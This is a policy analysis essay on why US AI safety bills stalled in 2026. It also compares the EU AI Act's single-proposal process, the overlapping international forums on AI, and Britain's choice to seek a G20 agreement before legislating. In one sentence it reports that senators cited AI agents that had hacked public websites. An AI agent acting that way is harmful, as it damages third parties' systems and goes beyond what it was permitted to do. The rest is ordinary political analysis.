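Removing rival bills would have left most of the obstacles in place. Agreement between the main sponsors would have helped much more. If Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar and Cantwell had all backed one text in September, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had supported it in the House, some but not all of the obstacles would have gone away.

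Preemption was probably the hardest subject to agree on. Scalise wanted a federal law to displace what he called "bad local policies", while Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak. In 2025 Cruz was only interested in light-touch rules, according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025), and Cantwell said she opposed that approach.

Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Hawley had called the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws "terrible policy". Even with all 53 Republican senators in favor, a bill needed seven Democratic votes, and it needed one more for each Republican who voted no. A strict ceiling on state laws with weak federal duties would have lost votes in both parties.

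A text that Cruz and Cantwell could both support would therefore have removed much of this obstacle in the Senate. That claim is nearly circular, though, so it matters more whether such a text existed. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ceiling won over some critics of the June draft within two months, which suggests that one might have.

Even if the Senate had agreed on a bill, House Speaker Johnson would not have had to hold a vote on it. He had signaled that the House would not act on AI before its recess, and House leaders had ignored the Kids Online Safety Act even though it won more than 90 votes in the Senate.

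House members can force a vote without the speaker's approval if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but the bill must first have spent 30 legislative days in committee. Duball reported that on July 21, two days before the FRONTIER Act came out, the two chambers had only 33 shared working days left in the year. The act would barely have qualified by December unless its supporters had attached it to an older bill.

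Trump's position was less fixed than his "hoax" post suggests. His White House had asked Congress for a national law in March, and in June he said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving the government a stake in them. He might have signed a bill that displaced state laws and required little of companies, but he would have been much less likely to sign one that met the safety groups' minimum terms. Overriding a veto would have required dozens of House Republicans to vote against him.

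An agreed bill could have put more pressure on both men, especially if Thune had publicly asked for a House vote. But it seems unlikely that it would have become law in 2026 unless at least Johnson had changed his mind. Their opposition is the strongest reason to think that Congress would have passed no law even if there had been only one bill.

The Senate would probably have made time for an agreed bill. Thune was one of its authors and could have scheduled it. Congress could still act quickly after the election when leaders wanted it to, as it did with the jobs act that became law on December 3. Cruz also treated the lame-duck session as a chance for a markup.

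The House recess was also a choice. Little time remained to pass a bill that nobody had finished, but that would have mattered much less if leaders had wanted to pass one. Kennedy was more pessimistic, telling Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill was certainly impossible before the midterms and probably impossible during the lame duck too. He had an interest in saying so, because he was offering his own narrow bill as the alternative.

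Scalise's preference for Guthrie over Obernolte is the best sign of a dispute over committee turf. The dispute seems to have been about who would write the bill rather than which committee would get it, since Obernolte was a member of Guthrie's committee. A text that Guthrie had helped write would have resolved it.

In the Senate, Cruz already chaired the committee that had received the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The bigger risk was leaving out Cantwell, who had held out against the 2022 privacy bill and, as the committee's senior Democrat, would normally become its chair in January. A deal between Cruz and Klobuchar that she opposed might have passed in 2026, but it would have little chance of getting through her committee in 2027.

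**Industry objections.** The Punchbowl report is the most direct evidence that a company, Anthropic, delayed the Senate bill. Its sources were unnamed, and they did not say whether the senators agreed with Anthropic or only feared its opposition. Anthropic's demand for public disclosures would have made the bill stricter, but its objection to injunctions would have made it weaker.

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar could have gone ahead without Anthropic if they had been sure of 60 votes. Losing its support would have hurt more if they were counting on industry backing to persuade Republicans, which is plausible because Republicans emphasized that companies should help shape any federal standard. An Illinois bill with a compulsory audit won over the largest developers, so negotiators could probably have overcome this obstacle.

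### The case for momentum

Some evidence suggests instead that the many bills were bringing a law closer. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development in September than before. Solender noted an unusual amount of cooperation between the parties. Bipartisan bills already existed, and Subramanyam and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were starting a caucus to represent small AI businesses and begin work on a federal framework.

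House Democratic leaders seem to have become more open to the Obernolte-Trahan effort. In June their party's AI commission rejected the first draft. By September, after the sponsors revised it, Jeffries was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. He didn't endorse the bill and may only have wanted to show that Democrats were active, but party leaders rarely promote a proposal they expect to oppose.

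Companies were asking for rules too. Lehane of OpenAI wrote that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection", and the heads of several AI companies said the industry should slow down. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation. The companies' requests removed one of the usual arguments against a law. But companies could support regulation in general and still object to particular powers, as Anthropic did.

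The bills themselves are harder to credit with this momentum. The September proposals mostly followed warnings from AI companies' own employees, and Hawley and Blumenthal justified their request for a vote by pointing to AI agents that had hacked public websites. But the earlier bills gave members something ready to promote when the warnings came, and Lieu, Trahan and Hawley all pushed texts they had written months before.

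Solender points out that crises have often led the parties to work together. After the pandemic began and a crowd attacked the Capitol, the Congress of 2021–2022 passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety. Alarming AI incidents had occurred by the fall of 2026, so Warner's "holy heck moment" may have been near. But President Biden wanted all three laws and signed them.

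## Do competing international proposals slow one another down?

Any member of Congress can introduce an AI bill. In the European Union, generally only the European Commission, its executive, can propose a law. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, can amend or reject a proposal or ask for a new one, but they can't introduce a rival. So the EU had one main bill on AI safety, the AI Act, and it passed. Agreements between countries are more like bills in Congress, because any government can start another set of talks.

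### One bill in the European Union

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released 19 months later. In the US Congress, a gap like this would probably have led to several new bills, but in the EU anyone who wanted to fill it had to amend the AI Act, as Parliament did in June 2023.

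The worst conflict over the EU AI Act was about amendments. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. They wanted codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

The Council can pass most laws if at least 55% of governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, vote for them. Four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the population. France, Germany and Italy together had nearly half, so they needed only one more country to block a law. Their paper was effectively a rival proposal, though not formally one.

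Negotiators reached a compromise that December after three days of talks. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for free, open models. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have stricter duties on testing, security and incident reports. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as systemic risks, and that the Act covers harms the American bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. But the Act does not require outside evaluation of models, which was controversial in Europe too.

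Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council gave its final approval on May 21.

Having only one bill probably helped the Act pass. The three governments could not wait for a bill from a friendlier sponsor. They could change the Act or try to block all of it, including the parts they liked. But the EU also has no president who can veto legislation, so the Act might have passed even if Parliament had been able to introduce a rival bill.

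The Commission can also end a proposal by withdrawing it. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI because it saw no prospect of agreement. Members of Parliament who still wanted the law could not reintroduce it themselves.

The argument over the Act continued after it passed. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and most rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, were due to apply a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were late. In 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay. As in Colorado, the delay gave critics of the law more time without requiring them to agree on a replacement.

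### What governments have agreed to

No international body has anything like the Commission's monopoly. By December 2026, governments were discussing AI in at least six separate processes:

| Process | Who takes part | What it commits them to | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 46 Council members, the EU and 11 other countries negotiated it | Countries that ratify it must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open for signature since September 2024; it did not have the five ratifications it needs by the end of 2025 |
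| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven large democracies and the EU | A voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Agreed in October 2023; companies have published reports on their compliance since 2025 |
| AI summits | Governments and companies the host invites | Voluntary declarations and company promises | Fourth summit held in New Delhi in February 2026 |
| UN panel and dialogue | All 193 UN members may join the dialogue; 40 experts sit on the panel | Nothing | First dialogue held in July 2026, second due in May 2027 |
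| US-China dialogue | The two governments | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and a spoken commitment on military AI | Channel agreed in September 2026, with few details |
| Manchester Compact | Members of the G20, a group of large economies | Nothing yet; G20 agreements are not legally binding | Britain hopes for agreement in November 2027 |

The convention is the only treaty among them, and its negotiators weakened it considerably. The United States and several other countries wanted it to cover only governments' own use of AI. The final text lets each country decide how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. A country could therefore ratify it without imposing any new duty on a frontier developer.

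At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul six months later, leading companies made a promise to publish safety frameworks, which 20 have now signed, according to CSIS. But the organizers renamed the 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, and CSIS describes a shift in these summits from safety toward investment, adoption and national sovereignty. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration.

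The UN General Assembly created its AI panel and dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The panel summarizes research, and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote and called the effort a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only Paraguay joined it in voting no, while 117 countries voted in favor, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

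Delegations from 163 countries came to the first dialogue in Geneva. The UN says the dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", so it ends with a summary by its two chairs. The chairs found four areas of emerging agreement on AI's benefits, unequal access to it, human rights and the need for cooperation. None of the four mentions testing advanced models or limiting their development, although safe AI was one of the meeting's main themes.

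The next chairs have a harder job because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a UN review in September 2027 (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Such an agreement would still not set rules.

The United States and China have the most advanced AI, but their talks have produced little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel. The two governments also used different names for their dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

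After presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

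### Does overlap help or hurt?

Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor introduced the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), which studies who may own and use plant genes. Agreements on farming, biodiversity, trade and patents all dealt with that question, and they conflicted with one another. Countries took their demands to whichever body was most likely to accept them, a practice called forum shopping. Negotiators often dealt with these conflicts by writing vague rules and leaving governments to sort out the details at home.

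Keohane and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that countries with widely differing interests may be unable to agree on a single comprehensive treaty, and that a loose set of agreements can do more. Willing countries can act without waiting for the rest, and governments can drop an agreement that fails without renegotiating the others. But they also warned that a badly designed set of institutions could produce confusion and weak rules.

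*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) applies this debate to AI. A single organization could have more political weight, save countries the cost of attending many meetings, and make forum shopping harder. But it could be slow to set up and hard to change, and strict rules might keep important countries from joining. Cihon and his coauthors thought that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation. They also expected fragmentation to last at least for a while, and so far it has.

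The safety framework is the best example of a useful experiment. Little more than two years after the companies' promise in Seoul, three American states had turned much of it into law. CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules, including the Seoul promises and the EU's code of practice, and found that all nine involve a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. The idea could spread without first winning every government's agreement. But companies were already developing such frameworks, so it might have spread without the Seoul summit.

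Forum shopping is also a danger, though for now a government that doesn't want international rules on frontier AI can avoid them without it. A government that dislikes the UN process can point to the G20, and China proposed another body, a World AI Cooperation Organization, in 2025. But a government needs a weaker forum only if a stronger one threatens to bind it. The UN dialogue cannot bind anyone, and governments can decline to ratify the Council of Europe's convention.

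### Why high stakes can delay a deal

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains delay in a way that doesn't depend on the number of forums. When countries expect an agreement to last, they have a good reason to keep it, because they would lose years of cooperation by cheating. But they also have good reason to fight over its terms, since they will have to live with them for a long time, and the result can be a war of attrition.

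The longer a technology will matter, the longer a country can hold out for its own terms and still come out ahead. Suppose each of two countries values a deal on its own terms at 3 a year, a deal on the other's terms at 2 a year, and no deal at 0. If the technology will matter for three years, accepting the other side's terms now is worth 6. Holding out is better only if the other side gives in in less than a year, since waiting a full year leaves two years at 3, which is also worth 6. If the technology will matter for 30 years, accepting now is worth 60, and holding out is better if the other side gives in in less than ten years.

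American and Chinese leaders talk about AI as something that will matter for decades, so on this view a serious agreement between them should take a long time. Fearon also argues that countries won't bargain hard over a deal they don't expect anyone to keep. That fits the record fairly well. Governments have quickly agreed to declarations and an incident channel, which require little of them, but have hardly begun to negotiate limits on AI development, which would be burdensome and hard to verify.

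The model assumes that both sides want a deal on some terms, which may not be true here. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He could have meant this or been bargaining.

### Has one forum weakened another?

There is little sign that governments leave one forum when another opens, or that they save their concessions for the forum they prefer. We would expect one or the other if the forums were slowing each other down.

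The United States is the most important test because it has changed its position the most. Under Joe Biden, it signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 and the Council of Europe convention in September 2024. Under Donald Trump, it refused to sign in Paris in February 2025 and voted against the UN panel a year later. Trump now prefers talks with China, but these began well after both rejections, so they can't have caused them. The disagreement also continued in those talks, where Trump resisted new limits while Xi called for safeguards (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

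The summits lost much of their focus on safety, more likely because governments had become more interested in attracting AI investment than because another forum had taken over the subject. The change was already visible in Paris, six months before the UN created its panel and dialogue.

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention were more likely to slow each other down. The Commission negotiated the convention for the EU's members and wanted it to fit the AI Act, whose text was still changing. This could have delayed the convention for years, but the Council of Europe adopted it on May 17, 2024, four days before the AI Act's final approval, so any delay was probably short.

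Rivalry is easier to find inside the UN. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, UN agencies have competed over AI as their donations have shrunk, and some have lobbied governments for stronger mandates at other agencies' expense. Governments responded by refusing to let a single UN office run the panel's secretariat. The rivalry resembles disputes between congressional committees, and it affected how the panel works.

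But the panel's biggest weakness came from a disagreement between governments. Developing countries wanted some influence over the panel, while richer ones strongly opposed any way for governments to influence it. They could not agree on detailed operating principles, so the founding resolution left the panel's procedures vague. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had represented the developing countries in these negotiations, so he knew the talks well but was not neutral.

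Overlapping forums also take time, which matters most to countries with few AI specialists. Preparing the first UN dialogue took eight months and drew 1,532 written submissions, though the meeting could not make rules. Three deadlines fall close together in 2027: the second dialogue in May, the UN review in September and the G20 summit in November. If forums compete, governments that like the Manchester Compact are likely to offer little at the UN that spring and more at the G20 that fall. If the main obstacle is disagreement between the major powers, the same few countries are likely to object at both.

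### Britain puts an agreement before a bill

Prime Minister Andy Burnham first said in September 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement on AI, presenting the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On November 30 he named the plan the Manchester Compact and set out four aims: humans should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

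The second and third aims are close to what Illinois already requires, so the largest developers should find them fairly easy to accept. The G20 also includes both the United States and China, while China is not in the G7. But that brings the two countries' disagreement into the negotiations, and the G20 usually acts by consensus.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about a British AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first, and that his government has set no timetable for a bill. Some members of Parliament want to move faster. In a House of Lords debate in June, Lord Holmes called for an AI regulation bill and an end to the government's "wait-and-see" approach (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for comprehensive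 legislation. The government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators.

Britain appears to be the clearest case of one proposal delaying another. The leaders of the governing Labour Party have decided to wait for an agreement that might not come. Split support can't explain the delay, because Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons in 2024 and could almost certainly pass a bill it wanted.

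But Labour had been putting off a bill long before anyone proposed the compact. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the legislation partly to align with the Trump administration. American opposition to regulation has therefore probably slowed the British bill more than the compact has so far.

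A reasonable argument for waiting is that a British law written now might differ from whatever the G20 agrees, which would give developers one more set of rules to follow. But California did not wait for Congress, nor did the EU wait for the G7. A compact agreed in November 2027 would also leave less than two years to pass a law before Britain must hold its next election.

Burnham has acknowledged that AI is advancing so quickly that governments may need to start introducing safeguards before the summit. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which his government is already taking through Parliament, would let ministers add some requirements, but he accepts that the bill does not cover the wider problems with AI.
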